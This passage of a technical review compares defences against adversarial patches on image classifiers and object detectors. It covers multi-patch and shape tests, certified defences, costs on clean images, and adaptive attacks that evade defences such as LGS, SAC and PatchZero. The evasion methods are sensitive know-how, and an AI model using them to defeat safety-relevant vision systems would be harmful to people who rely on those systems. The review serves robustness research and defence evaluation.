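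AdvCloak and AdvTshirt are a harder test because the attack method is new to the defence, but the people, picture sources and image size stay the same. The nuImages driving scenes change these as well, and this mattered more for NAPGuard than the new method did. It located one unfamiliar attack almost perfectly on INRIA but had difficulty finding the same attack on nuImages. A designer who wants to use NAPGuard in a car therefore needs to test it on new patches in driving scenes, because changing only the patches or only the scenes would not reveal the whole problem.

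## Several patches, other shapes and unknown sizes

A defence that can recognise a patch's content may still fail if the patch has an unexpected shape or size, or if there are several patches. In their SpaNN paper, Byrd Victorica and colleagues objected that earlier defences had focused on single patches, so it was unclear how sensitive those defences were to the number of patches. The same group then compared Saliuitl with other defences while varying the number and shape of the patches.

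### How the comparison varied the patches

The comparison uses YOLOv2 on INRIA and Pascal VOC, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For classification, Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised a new patch for each image to cause any wrong label. A single patch is a 32-by-32-pixel square placed at random. Tests with two or four patches keep the total area the same, so the patches also get smaller, to about 23 pixels wide for two and 16 for four.

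The object detection tests use the ready-made Princess patch. A single patch sits at the centre of a detected object and covers 20% of its bounding box. When there are two patches, each covers 10%, and they lie diagonally opposite each other around the centre. In the multi-object test, every object detected in the clean image gets its own patch. A triangular patch is a square patch doubled in area and cut in half along the diagonal.

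Splitting a patch helps an attacker who optimises the pieces together. On ImageNet, one patch changed the label of 89.6% of images, two changed 94.3% and four changed 98.5%. But Byrd Victorica and colleagues did not optimise the triangles or adapt the Princess patch to its new arrangements. Two Princess patches worked on 21.5% of INRIA images, slightly fewer than the 22.9% for one, and only 8.9% of the triangles worked on ImageNet.

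For each test, they tried many settings of every rival defence and reported the one that best balanced recovering attacked images against spoiling clean ones, so these defences' results are probably better than they would be in practice.

### Splitting one patch into several

The table shows the recovery rates on ImageNet.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Four patches | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
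| Saliuitl | 88.7% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 50.7% |
| NutNet | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| PAD | 88.4% | 86.2% | 82.2% | 51.7% |
| Jedi | 81.0% | 67.5% | 60.3% | 42.0% |
| Themis | 92.9% | 17.9% | 9.5% | 44.2% |
| SAC | 86.7% | 18.1% | 14.3% | 37.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 59.5% | 9.9% | 6.3% | 19.6% |

Themis has the highest recovery rate with one patch but almost the lowest with four, because its vote can handle only one patch. The smaller patches also fill less of its search window, but results from a second version of Themis suggest that the vote is the main problem. Byrd Victorica and colleagues set this version's limit on patch size to half the true value. Its window therefore fits either each of two patches exactly, if they halved its area, or each of four, if they halved its width. This version still recovered only 17.4% of attacks with two patches and 8.6% with four.

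SAC's results fall almost as sharply, probably because its shape-completion step looks for one square that nearly matches the segmenter's mask. If the mask shows two equal patches far apart, a square that fits one misses the other completely. The number of wrong pixels then equals the square's area, so no square passes and SAC treats the image as clean. SAC's published code has functions for several patches, but Byrd Victorica and colleagues considered them unfair to use because they require the number of patches in advance.

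NutNet and PAD mark all suspicious areas at once, so additional patches make much less difference. The patches were also large enough to survive PAD's last clean-up step, which removes areas narrower than about 8 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The smallest patches here were about twice that width. Jedi's larger drop may be due to patch size, since a small patch fills less of the window in which Jedi measures entropy.

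A defence designed for several patches may not work for every task. TVR flags blocks of an image where neighbouring pixels vary unusually strongly. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it recovered 91.5% of attacks with one patch and 82.6% with four. But on INRIA, it recovered only 19.7% with one patch and 12.9% with two.

### When the size is wrong

Halving the size limit lowered Themis's recovery rate against single patches on ImageNet from 92.9% to 86.6%. This modest loss fits the earlier finding that covering part of a patch is often enough.

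In object detection, the smaller limit raised Themis's recovery rate from 22.7% to 28.8% on INRIA and from 15.9% to 21.6% on VOC. Patches in these tests scale with the objects that carry them, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues had set the full limit to the largest patch in each data set. A window that large is mostly empty when it lies over an ordinary patch, so Themis may not mark it. Overestimating the patch size can therefore harm Themis more than underestimating it, while the reverse is true for PatchCleanser.

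In their benchmark of detector defences, Zheng and colleagues found that larger patches were easier to locate but left AP lower after the defence. A likely reason is that a large patch attacks more strongly and hides more of the person, and blacking it out does not reveal what it hid. SAC tends to draw masks that are too small and stay within the patch, while PAD's masks often include large areas of background.

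### PatchCleanser's low score

PatchCleanser's recovery rate of 59.5% against single patches is surprisingly low. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers 2.04% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. *PatchCleanser* certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against patches of almost exactly this size, or about 73% of the images that its Vision Transformer classifies correctly without a defence. The Saliuitl comparison includes only images that the classifier labels correctly, so the recovery rate should be at least about 73%, unless ResNet-50 is much less accurate on masked images than the Vision Transformer.

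The appendix only partly explains the result. Byrd Victorica and colleagues list settings of 3, 12 and 18 masks along each axis, but not the default of 6. They also do not state the limit on patch size. If that limit was too low, some patches would not have fitted under any mask.

The damage to clean images also suggests a problem with the set-up. PatchCleanser spoiled 57.2% of the clean images in the single-patch test but 6.4% in the four-patch test, although the clean images were nearly the same in both. Byrd Victorica and colleagues must have chosen different settings for the two tests. If they always chose the setting with the largest gap between recovered attacks and spoiled clean images, the four-patch setting would have recovered less than 10% of the single-patch attacks. That would be hard to reconcile with the certificates, so this test is weak evidence against PatchCleanser within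 its own threat model. A drop with two or four patches is expected, because its proof covers only one.

### Triangles and other shapes

Every defence in the ImageNet table recovers far fewer attacks when the patch is a triangle than when it is a single square. The triangle has the same area as the square but is about 45 pixels wide instead of 32. A 32-pixel window can contain at most 83% of it, just below the 85% that Themis requires by default. If PatchCleanser was set for patches up to 32 pixels wide, its masks with 18 positions along each axis were 42 pixels wide and could not cover the whole triangle.

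Saliuitl does not assume a shape, but its recovery rate still falls from 88.7% to 50.7%. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suspect the network's square filters are responsible, and suggest that a triangle leaves a sparser pattern of strong neurons in the feature map than a square does.

An experiment in the Saliuitl paper supports this explanation. When selecting pixels to inpaint, Saliuitl normally discards strong neurons outside dense clusters. Without this filter, its recovery rate for triangles rose from 50.7% to 84.2% on ImageNet and from 85.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10. The filter had evidently removed neurons that would have helped Saliuitl locate the patch. Turning it off also made Saliuitl spoil 20.9% of the clean images on ImageNet, but did almost no damage on CIFAR-10.

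When Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested perfect inpainting by restoring the original pixels, the recovery rate for ImageNet triangles rose to 90.5%. Saliuitl can therefore mark enough of the triangle in most cases. The remaining failures in normal use could come from poor inpainting or from missed alarms, because a false alarm does no harm when the true pixels are available, so the alarm can be much more sensitive in this test.

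The ImageNet results probably exaggerate the effect of shape. If an unoptimised triangle changes a picture's label, the network had probably only just classified that picture correctly, and almost any change to it may cause another error. Consistent with this, PAD spoiled 46.1% of the clean versions of these pictures, compared with 20.7% of the clean pictures in the single-square test.

Zheng and colleagues tested patches of other shapes. AP was 78.6% for circular patches and 84.2% for dog-shaped ones with PAD, and about 83% for both with NutNet. They conclude that these two defences are robust to changes in patch shape. They also argue that NAPGuard does worse on irregular patches because it was trained on rectangular ones and marks patches with rectangular boxes.

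NAPGuard's AP was 78.5% for square patches, 75.5% for circular ones, 74.1% for dog-shaped ones and 52.2% for the rectangular patches of AdvCloak. Each shape came from a different attack, so these results do not isolate the effect of shape. Since AP was lowest for rectangular patches, the attack method probably mattered more than the outline.

### ObjectSeeker with several patches

The object-detection tests give a different ranking. The table shows the recovery rates on INRIA.

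| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Triangle | Patch on every object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker | 65.2% | 59.7% | 64.9% | 41.9% |
| Saliuitl | 59.1% | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.5% |
| PAD | 31.8% | 17.7% | 31.6% | 22.4% |
| NutNet | 31.8% | 9.7% | 3.5% | 12.9% |
| Jedi | 30.3% | 19.4% | 19.3% | 17.3% |
| Themis | 22.7% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 9.5% |

The first three columns are based on only 57 to 66 effective attacks each, but ObjectSeeker also had the highest recovery rate in all four of the larger VOC tests. It did almost equally well against squares and triangles, as expected of a defence that does not use the patch's outline.

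More surprisingly, a second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's recovery rate by only 5.5 percentage points on INRIA. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suggest that its cuts still worked because of where the patches were. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 100 pixels wide and 250 high. A central square that covers 20% of the box leaves 36% of the pedestrian visible above it and the same below. Two squares of 10% each, touching diagonally at the centre, leave 30% on each side, so one horizontal cut can still hide both. A cut that hides only one of them may also be enough, because the remaining patch is small and its maker did not optimise it for this arrangement. The test is therefore weak evidence of how ObjectSeeker would handle patches placed to defeat every cut.

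With a patch on every object, ObjectSeeker's recovery rate falls to 41.9%. The score is also stricter in this test, because an image counts as recovered only if none of the original objects is missing. If ObjectSeeker had an independent 65% chance of restoring each hidden object, it would restore both of two hidden objects only 42% of the time. Saliuitl's lead on INRIA is 10 images out of 179, and on VOC ObjectSeeker led by 42.8% to 39.6%.

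### Why two evaluations of ObjectSeeker disagree

Jing and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN did worse with ObjectSeeker than with no defence against 10 of 11 patches. In the Saliuitl comparison, which differed in several ways, ObjectSeeker recovered from about twice as many single-patch attacks on INRIA as PAD did.

| | PAD comparison | Saliuitl comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attack goal | Hiding people, though DPatch attacks boxes and labels together | Hiding objects |
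| Patches per image | On almost every visible pedestrian, except for DPatch | On one object in three tests, on every detected object in the fourth |
| Detectors | Faster R-CNN and four versions of YOLO, including YOLOv2 | YOLOv2 |
| Main score | mAP | Recovery rate on images where the attack worked |

Differences in detector and images cannot fully explain the disagreement. Both evaluations include YOLOv2 on INRIA, and Jing and colleagues measured a higher mAP for PAD than for ObjectSeeker in that setting too.

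ObjectSeeker keeps every box that the detector finds in the full image, so with the same detector settings, only additional boxes can lower its mAP below that of the undefended detector. These may be duplicates, boxes around part of a person or boxes where there is no object. Byrd Victorica and colleagues observed that ObjectSeeker produced many duplicates and false objects in their own tests. These extra boxes do not affect the recovery rate as long as no original object is missing.

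Their second score, the adversarial nmAP, does count them. It is the defended detector's mAP on successfully attacked images divided by the undefended detector's mAP on the clean originals, with the detector's own clean output as the correct answer. ObjectSeeker beat PAD in all eight object-detection tests by recovery rate, but in only four by adversarial nmAP. With one patch on INRIA, ObjectSeeker's adversarial nmAP was 60.4% and PAD's was 51.7%, but with two patches PAD led 53.5% to 50.4%. Saliuitl scored higher than ObjectSeeker in all eight tests. Both scores used the same pictures, patches and detector, so the choice of score affects the ranking.

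Tuning may add to this effect. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried nine values each for ObjectSeeker's pruning threshold and its confidence threshold for covered images, and chose the best settings separately for each score. A low confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which can raise the recovery rate but lower mAP.

ObjectSeeker, PAD and NutNet all did worse when every object on INRIA carried a patch instead of just one. ObjectSeeker's adversarial nmAP fell from 60.4% to 24.9%, PAD's from 51.7% to 23.3%, and NutNet's from 62.7% to 29.6%. The larger number of patches therefore doesn't by itself explain why ObjectSeeker did so much worse than the others in Jing and colleagues' tests.

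The attack goal may explain why ObjectSeeker hardly raised the mAP against DPatch, even though DPatch normally uses one square per image, which is within ObjectSeeker's limit. If false boxes caused much of the damage, ObjectSeeker could not have repaired it. Neither evaluation measures the damage from false boxes separately.

### Certified defences in the benchmark

A third evaluation suggests that ObjectSeeker can also do well when the score is AP. Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard separately from the main benchmark, restricting the attack to suit the certified defences' threat models. They used T-SEA patches and ObjectSeeker's default settings. The table shows the AP for people with one patch and with two.

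| Defence | YOLOv3, one | YOLOv3, two | Faster R-CNN, one | Faster R-CNN, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20% | 29.83% | 43.67% | 41.04% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16% | 68.91% | 71.45% | 71.03% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50% | 68.32% | 70.63% | 70.04% |
| SAC | 61.92% | 58.51% | 67.35% | 65.62% |
| PAD | 86.57% | 80.24% | 84.74% | 81.31% |
| NutNet | 87.42% | 84.04% | 86.12% | 83.57% |

PAD and NutNet score higher than both certified defences, but a second patch lowers ObjectSeeker's AP by less than half a percentage point, compared with 3 to 6 points for PAD. These figures measure performance against one known attack, not what the certified defences guarantee. ObjectSeeker's default cuts do not certify it against two patches, so its stable AP in that test is an empirical result. DetectorGuard's figures are harder to interpret because it is designed to raise an alarm, and its AP depends on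 how one scores the alarms.

Zheng and colleagues give no three-patch results for the certified defences. They note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. PAD and NutNet still had an AP above 80% with three patches.

With one patch, ObjectSeeker raised the AP of Faster R-CNN by about 28 percentage points. The use of this detector and AP therefore cannot by itself explain why ObjectSeeker was harmful in Jing and colleagues' tests. The remaining possible causes are the presence of patches on almost every pedestrian, the particular patches used and ObjectSeeker's settings.

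The benchmark does not settle why ObjectSeeker failed in the PAD comparison, partly because it is unclear how Zheng and colleagues counted patches. One patch lowered the AP of YOLOv3 to 32.20%, which would be surprising if most images showed several people and only one of them carried a patch. Either most images showed one person, or "one patch" means one per person. If it means one per person, ObjectSeeker coped with patches on several people, and the number of patches would be a less likely reason for its failure. Finding the cause would require running ObjectSeeker with the same settings on the same pictures, first with one pedestrian carrying a patch and then with all of them carrying one.

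## Attackers who know the defence

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker optimised a patch against the classifier or object detector and ignored the defence. An adaptive attack also tries to get past the defence. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows all of the defence's settings and the weights of any trained network it includes. The assumption is cautious but realistic, because most of these defences have public code that an attacker can practise on.

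### How LGS and digital watermarking failed

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested two early defences that clean an image before it is classified. LGS darkens areas where pixel values change sharply, and digital watermarking masks areas with an unusually strong influence on the classifier. They used the same classifiers as the original papers and came close to the published results with an ordinary attack. They then tested attacks that took the cleaning step into account. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly.

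| Defence | Attacker | 42-pixel patch | 52-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Knows the defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Knows the defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Both defences failed even though the attacker could only place patches in the corners of the picture.

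The result also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. A classifier's true robustness is the share of images it labels correctly whatever patch the attacker chooses. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers try particular attacks, each of which gives only an upper bound. For LGS and 42-pixel patches, the bound was 78% with the ordinary attack and 14% with the better one. A certificate gives a lower bound instead, and a stronger attack can't push accuracy below it.

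Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed the first certified defence against patches. It treats every pixel under the patch as a range from 0 to 1, keeps the other pixels fixed, and works out the range of possible outputs. For example, suppose the correct label's score exceeds its rival's by 2a + b − c, where pixels a, b and c have values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5. If the patch covers c, the lead is between 1.0 and 2.0, so the correct label always wins. If the patch covers a, the lead is between −0.1 and 1.9, so the image gets no certificate against a patch that could go anywhere. In a real network, the calculation runs layer by layer and the ranges become wider than necessary, so an image may fail to get a certificate even if no successful attack on it exists.

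After this, good results against ready-made patches were no longer convincing evidence of robustness. Several later defences included informed attackers in their design. *Segment and Complete* (SAC) and PatchZero trained their networks on attacks against themselves, and Xu and colleagues criticised earlier work for rarely considering such attacks. But when Zheng and colleagues prepared their 2025 benchmark, they found adaptive attacks in the original papers on SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, and had to design their own for PAD, NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and LGS.

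### Does a stealthier patch attack less well?

Defenders often argue that if a patch needs strong activations or high entropy to work, removing them to avoid detection should also weaken the attack.

*ODDR* (2023), which divides an image into fragments and looks for outliers, argues that a patch altered to evade this defence stops being effective. Its adaptive attack forced the patch's statistics to match the average of randomly chosen fragments from the clean image. The patch's fragments no longer formed a separate group, but the patch also lost its ability to lower the accuracy of the classifier or detector. Tarchoun and colleagues found something similar with Jedi when they tried to make effective patches with low entropy.

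Han and colleagues tested Themis against an attacker who penalised the strong activations it looks for. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the detection rate reportedly fell to 82.1%, but the attack success rate also fell, to 7.9%, so the attack lost most of its strength. The two percentages don't show how many patches both worked and escaped detection, but if they cover the same attempts, the share is between zero and 7.9%. The main figures on informed attackers match those in the ScaleCert paper, so the test may have used an image classifier instead of a video detector.

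Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested the trade-off more systematically for Saliuitl. Their attacker tried to hide people from YOLOv2 in INRIA pictures while keeping Saliuitl's alarm score low. They made five patches for each of seven stealth weights (0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95), which set how much the second aim counted. Stealthier patches reduced Saliuitl's detection accuracy and recovery rate but hid people much less often. Byrd Victorica and colleagues conclude that Saliuitl is robust to adaptive attacks.

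A weaker patch can still be a better choice for the attacker. The recovery rate covers only patches that work without a defence, so the share that succeeds despite the defence depends on both the recovery rate and the share that works without a defence. The following numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary patch | Stealthier patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that work without the defence | 50% | 25% |
| Share of these that the defence recovers | 60% | 10% |
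| Attacks that work despite the defence | 20% | 22.5% |

The stealthier patch is only half as effective without a defence, yet it succeeds slightly more often against the defended system. To show that a defence is robust, its designers need to find the weight at which the most attacks succeed against it, and show that few succeed even at that weight.

The trade-off may also be weaker for some kinds of patch. Dutta and Zhang's low-visibility patches fooled a classifier and got past six defences, though they weren't designed to evade any of them. But these patches were large, and each worked on only one picture. An attacker who needs a single printed patch for many scenes has less freedom, so making it stealthy probably involves a bigger trade-off.

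### Penalising one feature

A penalty on one feature is probably not the strongest attack available. Byrd Victorica and colleagues object that earlier tests, including those of Themis and Jedi, let the attacker work only against the feature that the defence uses to find patches. By default, Themis ignores strong activations unless they fill more than 85% of a search window, so an attacker who suppresses all of them weakens the attack more than necessary. The test therefore exaggerates how much avoiding detection weakens an attack.

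The attacker in Saliuitl's published test targeted the alarm score directly, so the patch only had to change in ways that affected the alarm. This makes the test stronger, but it covers only part of the defence. Saliuitl can raise an alarm and then fail to restore the missing person, so an attacker might let the alarm go off and try to make the recovery fail. The published test did not include this attack, and it used only single patches and one data set.

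The same patches also lowered the recovery rates of most of the other defences, including PAD and NutNet, even though the attacker knew nothing about those defences. PAD, NutNet and Saliuitl measure different properties, but all three may partly respond to the same thing, such as noisy texture. If so, combining them would protect less than their separate results suggest.

ObjectSeeker was the exception. Byrd Victorica and colleagues explain that it doesn't rely on the patch's content, so it can only benefit when stealth makes a patch weaker.

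### Adaptive attacks in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues compared how nine defences performed against ordinary and adaptive attacks. They repeated the original adaptive attack for the five defences whose papers already included one. The table shows the attacker's aim and the outcome they describe.

| Defence | Attacker's aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | Make the patch consistent with its surroundings | Largely unaffected |
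| DIFFender | As in its own paper | Less affected than NutNet |
| Z-Mask | As in its own paper | Relatively robust |
| Jedi | As in its own paper | Relatively robust |
| NutNet | As in its own paper | More affected than DIFFender |
| NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO | Stop the defence's network from reporting the patch | Affected |
| SAC | As in its own paper | Easily bypassed |
| LGS | Make the patch smooth | Easily bypassed |

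Zheng and colleagues attribute the better results of Z-Mask and Jedi to a trade-off for the attacker. They consider strong activations and high entropy universal properties of patches, so suppressing them to evade the defence weakens the attack. LGS fared worse because only some patches have the steep pixel changes it looks for.

For PAD and DIFFender, the main explanation is that attacks are hard to optimise. PAD's segmentation network, SAM, is large and complex, and the differences in meaning that PAD relies on are hard to express as an optimisation objective. DIFFender's diffusion model has a random element, which makes an adaptive patch harder to train.

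"Relatively robust" describes how little a defence's performance drops when the attacker knows it, not how well it performs overall. Jedi, Z-Mask and DIFFender had the three lowest mean APs in the benchmark's main test, and NutNet had the highest. A defence that already fails against many ordinary patches has less performance to lose to an informed attacker. If the same averages applied here, NutNet could lose 20 points to an adaptive attack and still do about as well as DIFFender does against an ordinary one.

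In SAC's own paper, its mAP against an attacker who targeted the whole defence was only five points below its mAP on clean images. But Zheng and colleagues repeated that adaptive attack and found SAC easy to bypass. The two tests used different images, and Zheng's benchmark put a patch on every labelled person, but it is unclear which difference mattered.

### Why a missing gradient is weak evidence

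To improve a patch efficiently, an attacker needs to know how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. The gradient gives this information for an ordinary network, but some defences make it hard to compute or use. The output of a hard cut-off changes only when a value crosses it, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a random step gives a different answer each time.

These obstacles make a successful patch harder to find, but one may still exist. LGS, for example, contains a cut-off, and Naseer and colleagues had claimed that it resisted a well-known method for attacking such defences. Chiang and colleagues found that the rest of LGS still gave the attacker enough information to find a patch that worked.

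Attackers can also manage without the model's own gradient. Dutta and Zhang's attack usually succeeded even against classifiers whose internals were hidden. Attackers can overcome randomness in a defence too, because they already optimise for average success to make printed patches work at unpredictable angles and in changing light.

PAD's result is especially uncertain. Zheng and colleagues did not attack the complete defence because they could not trace gradients through SAM. Instead, they constrained a patch to match its surroundings in the two ways that PAD is supposed to check. The result therefore depends on whether PAD works as described. As printed, PAD's formula for mutual information may respond to noisy texture instead of unrelated content. If the code does the same, the attack targeted the wrong property, and PAD may be more vulnerable than it appeared.

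A failed attack shows only that one attacker, using one method and limited computing time, did not find a harmful patch. A proof of robustness avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a search.

### A new attack on patch segmenters

A later attack defeated both SAC and PatchZero, despite their training against informed attackers. The project behind it began with *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022), which argued that an ideal cleaning step would turn any input into the nearest normal one, leaving ordinary images unchanged.

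As an approximation, they combined three rules about what normal images look like. The first blacks out rectangular areas with too much fine detail, unless a depth map shows the edge of a real object there. The second blacks out pixels in areas with many bright, saturated colours, and the third replaces colours that are rare in the training images. They tested the rules with Faster R-CNN on 165 images from a driving simulator.

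| Condition | mAP |
|---|---|
| Clean images, no defence | 44.67% |
| Ordinary attack, no defence | 19.33% |
| Ordinary attack, with the rules | 44.33% |
| Adaptive attack that kept colours within the rules | 43.33% |
| Adaptive attack with a greyscale patch | 38.00% |

The greyscale attack, which came from an outside evaluation team, did the most damage to the defended system. If Feng and colleagues had tried only the other adaptive attack, their defence would have seemed almost unaffected. The experiment provides little evidence about hiding attacks, because the undefended detector found about as many real objects under attack as without it. Most of the damage came from false objects, which rose from 0.81 to 7.2 per image.

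In December 2024, Feng and colleagues published a revised and largely different version under the name OODSmoother (OOD for "out-of-distribution"). Using 100-by-100-pixel patches, their new adaptive attack reduced the mAP with SAC from 53.6% to 6.2% on COCO, and with PatchZero from 68.9% to 7.0% on Pascal VOC. The set-up evidently differed from SAC's original test, where mAP was only 49.0% even on clean images, but with scores this low, both defences almost certainly failed.

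As these failures show, training a defence against attacks on itself has limits because it covers only the attacks that the designers can produce. The shape-completion step in *Segment and Complete* offers little protection here because it relies on the segmenter's mask, so an attack that makes the mask badly wrong also defeats this step.

OODSmoother proposes a defence called SemPrior as a remedy. As its name suggests, SemPrior adds prior knowledge about the meaning of image content, so that the defence depends less on what a segmenter learns. The depth-map condition in the 2022 paper is a simple example of outside knowledge. It relies on the fact that the printed detail on a flat sticker has no matching edges in depth. SemPrior is still an empirical defence, so confidence in it depends on how hard others try to break it.

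Li and colleagues use adversarial training, which has no separate cleaning step for an attacker to mislead, and an evaluator can use the detector's ordinary gradients. A good result is therefore less likely to occur just because something obstructed the search for an effective patch, but it is still an upper bound on the detector's robustness.

### What a certificate covers

ObjectSeeker's guarantee for a certified object holds even if the attacker knows every line and threshold the defence uses. Chiang and colleagues point out that certificates against square patches also cover any shape that fits inside the square, because an attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged.

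In the tests with YOLOR, most objects had no certificate against patches placed over them, and an informed attacker can target those objects. The attacker can also try attacks that the threat model does not cover, such as placing several patches or creating false objects instead of hiding real ones.

For objects without a certificate, ObjectSeeker needs adaptive tests like any other defence. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested it with patches designed to evade Saliuitl, so its good result doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who had studied its cuts.

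## What the defences cost on images without a patch

Most cameras will rarely capture an adversarial patch, so a defence runs almost entirely on clean images. If it covers posters or faces in those images, or adds boxes around objects that don't exist, it may do more harm than it prevents.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a camera records 10,000 frames, 10 of which contain a patch that works. The frame counts are invented, but the rates come from the comparison by Byrd Victorica and colleagues, for single patches on INRIA.

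| | PAD | Saliuitl |
|---|---|---|
| Lost prediction rate | 30% | 1.5% |
| Clean frames spoiled, out of 9,990 | 2,997 | 150 |
| Recovery rate | 31.8% | 59.1% |
| Attacked frames saved, out of 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Frames spoiled for each one saved | about 1,000 | 25 |

PAD saves half as many frames as Saliuitl and spoils 20 times as many. A defence saves more frames than it spoils only if the share of attacked frames, a, is large enough. The break-even point is where

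a / (1 − a) = lost prediction rate / recovery rate

For PAD, this gives a = 49%, so nearly half of all frames would have to contain a working patch. For Saliuitl, a = 2.5%, or one frame in 40.

The calculation gives every frame the same weight. A guard might accept many spoiled frames to catch one intruder, and a detector that loses a pedestrian in one frame may find them again in the next. But if a defence mistakes a poster for a patch, it will probably keep doing so while the poster is in view.

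### Lost objects and extra boxes

For object detection, Byrd Victorica and colleagues also report the clean nmAP, which is the mAP on clean images with the defence divided by the mAP without it. As with the adversarial nmAP, the detector's own output on clean images serves as the correct answer. The table gives the results for the clean versions of images on which a single patch worked.

| Defence | Lost predictions, INRIA | Lost predictions, VOC | Clean nmAP, INRIA | Clean nmAP, VOC |
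|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliuitl | 1.5% | 2.9% | 99.98% | 99.5% |
| NutNet | 15.2% | 15.4% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| PAD | 30.3% | 25.7% | 62.5% | 73.1% |
| Jedi | 45.5% | 45.5% | 63.9% | 59.3% |
| Themis | 0% | 1.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ObjectSeeker | 0% | 0.6% | 100% | 96.0% |

The INRIA rates come from only 66 images, so Saliuitl's 1.5% is a single image. The zeros for Themis and ObjectSeeker are also imprecise, because a defence that spoils 4% of clean images could spoil none in a sample of 66. The VOC figures are more reliable because they come from about 1,400 images. On VOC, ObjectSeeker and Themis spoiled fewer images than Saliuitl, although Themis recovered from far fewer attacks.

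The lost prediction rate, like the recovery rate, does not reflect ObjectSeeker's duplicate and false boxes. In the VOC test with a patch on every object, ObjectSeeker lost predictions on 0.5% of the clean images, but its clean nmAP was 89.4%. The two figures may come from different settings, because the researchers looked for the best trade-off on each score separately, but extra boxes are the most likely reason for the gap.

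With single patches on VOC, ObjectSeeker likewise recovered more attacks than Saliuitl (64.8% vs. 54.0%) but had a lower adversarial nmAP (46.3% vs. 50.9%). Extra boxes may not matter much to a guard looking for intruders, but they might make a car brake for an object that isn't there.

### The conflict over PAD

In their own tests of PAD, Jing and colleagues found that it barely reduced detection accuracy on clean images. On INRIA, mAP fell from 96.13% to 96.11% with Faster R-CNN. With YOLOv2, it fell from 90.13% to 89.77%. The Saliuitl comparison also used YOLOv2, so the choice of detector does not explain the conflict between the two sets of results.

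The choice of images may explain a little of the damage, because Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured it only on clean versions of images where the attack had worked. A patch probably works most easily on objects the detector is already unsure of, and a defence can easily lose those objects too. But when every object carried a patch, the attack worked on 179 of the 288 INRIA images, and PAD spoiled the clean versions of 45 of those. Even if it had spoiled none of the other 109 images, its lost prediction rate for the whole set would have been about 16%.

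PAD's settings were also different. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried nine values of its percentile threshold, from 10 to 90, and reported the best trade-off. They ranked the defences by recovery rate minus lost prediction rate, which weights a recovered attack and a spoiled clean image equally. If they chose the settings by the same measure, they may have accepted a lot of damage for a little more recovery. However, the nine values included PAD's default of 80, and at each one PAD either spoiled more than 5% of the clean images or recovered no attacks. Neither result at the default setting fits what Jing and colleagues report, so tuning is not the whole explanation.

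The lost prediction rate also differs from mAP in that it counts images, while mAP pools the objects from all of them. Suppose a test set has 100 images of five people each, and PAD hides one person in each of 30 images. The lost prediction rate is 30%, but only 30 of the 500 people, or 6%, are lost. Counting images could therefore make a modest loss look severe, but it can't explain PAD's low clean nmAP, which also pools objects.

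A more promising explanation is that the two groups counted different things as correct. Byrd Victorica and colleagues took the detector's clean output as the correct answer and ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.4. If PAD lowers a person's confidence from 0.45 to 0.35, that person no longer counts as detected. The person would still count if low-confidence boxes were kept.

The choice of object classes could matter even more. Detectors trained on COCO detect bags, bicycles and cars as well as people, and mAP gives each class equal weight. Suppose that, with PAD, the AP on clean images is 99.6% for people but 50% for each of three rarer classes. The mAP is then (99.6 + 3 × 50) / 4, or 62.4%. If Jing and colleagues counted only people and Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted every class, both results could be correct. Scoring the same PAD output both ways would test this.

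### Clean images in the benchmark

The independent benchmark by Zheng and colleagues measures only how well detectors find people. The table shows how many percentage points each defence took off the average clean AP of 92.70%, and the most it took off for any one detector.

| Defence | Average loss | Largest loss | Detector with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0 | 0 | – |
| Ad-YOLO | 0.01 | 0.03 | DDETR |
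| NAPGuard | 0.02 | 0.13 | DDETR |
| PAD | 1.29 | 5.00 | YOLOv7 |
| Z-Mask | 1.71 | 2.47 | YOLOv2 |
| NutNet | 3.29 | 8.38 | YOLOv7 |
| Jedi | 4.84 | 7.52 | DDETR |
| LGS | 6.06 | 9.94 | CenterNet |
| DIFFender | 6.15 | 15.92 | DDETR |

PAD's loss with YOLOv2 was 0.74 points, much closer to the result of Jing and colleagues than to that of Byrd Victorica and colleagues. This fits the idea that PAD leaves most people visible and mainly damages other parts of the picture. NutNet's average loss was larger than the 0.4% that its designers reported. Its loss of over 8 points with YOLOv7 may explain why that detector did slightly worse under attack with NutNet than with no defence.

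SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which all learned to recognise patches from examples, had almost no effect on performance on clean images. A network that responds only to patches like its training examples is unlikely to react to a clean image, but SAC also missed most naturalistic patches for the same reason. Defences with broader assumptions, such as PAD and NutNet, catch more kinds of patch but also wrongly flag more regions of ordinary scenes.

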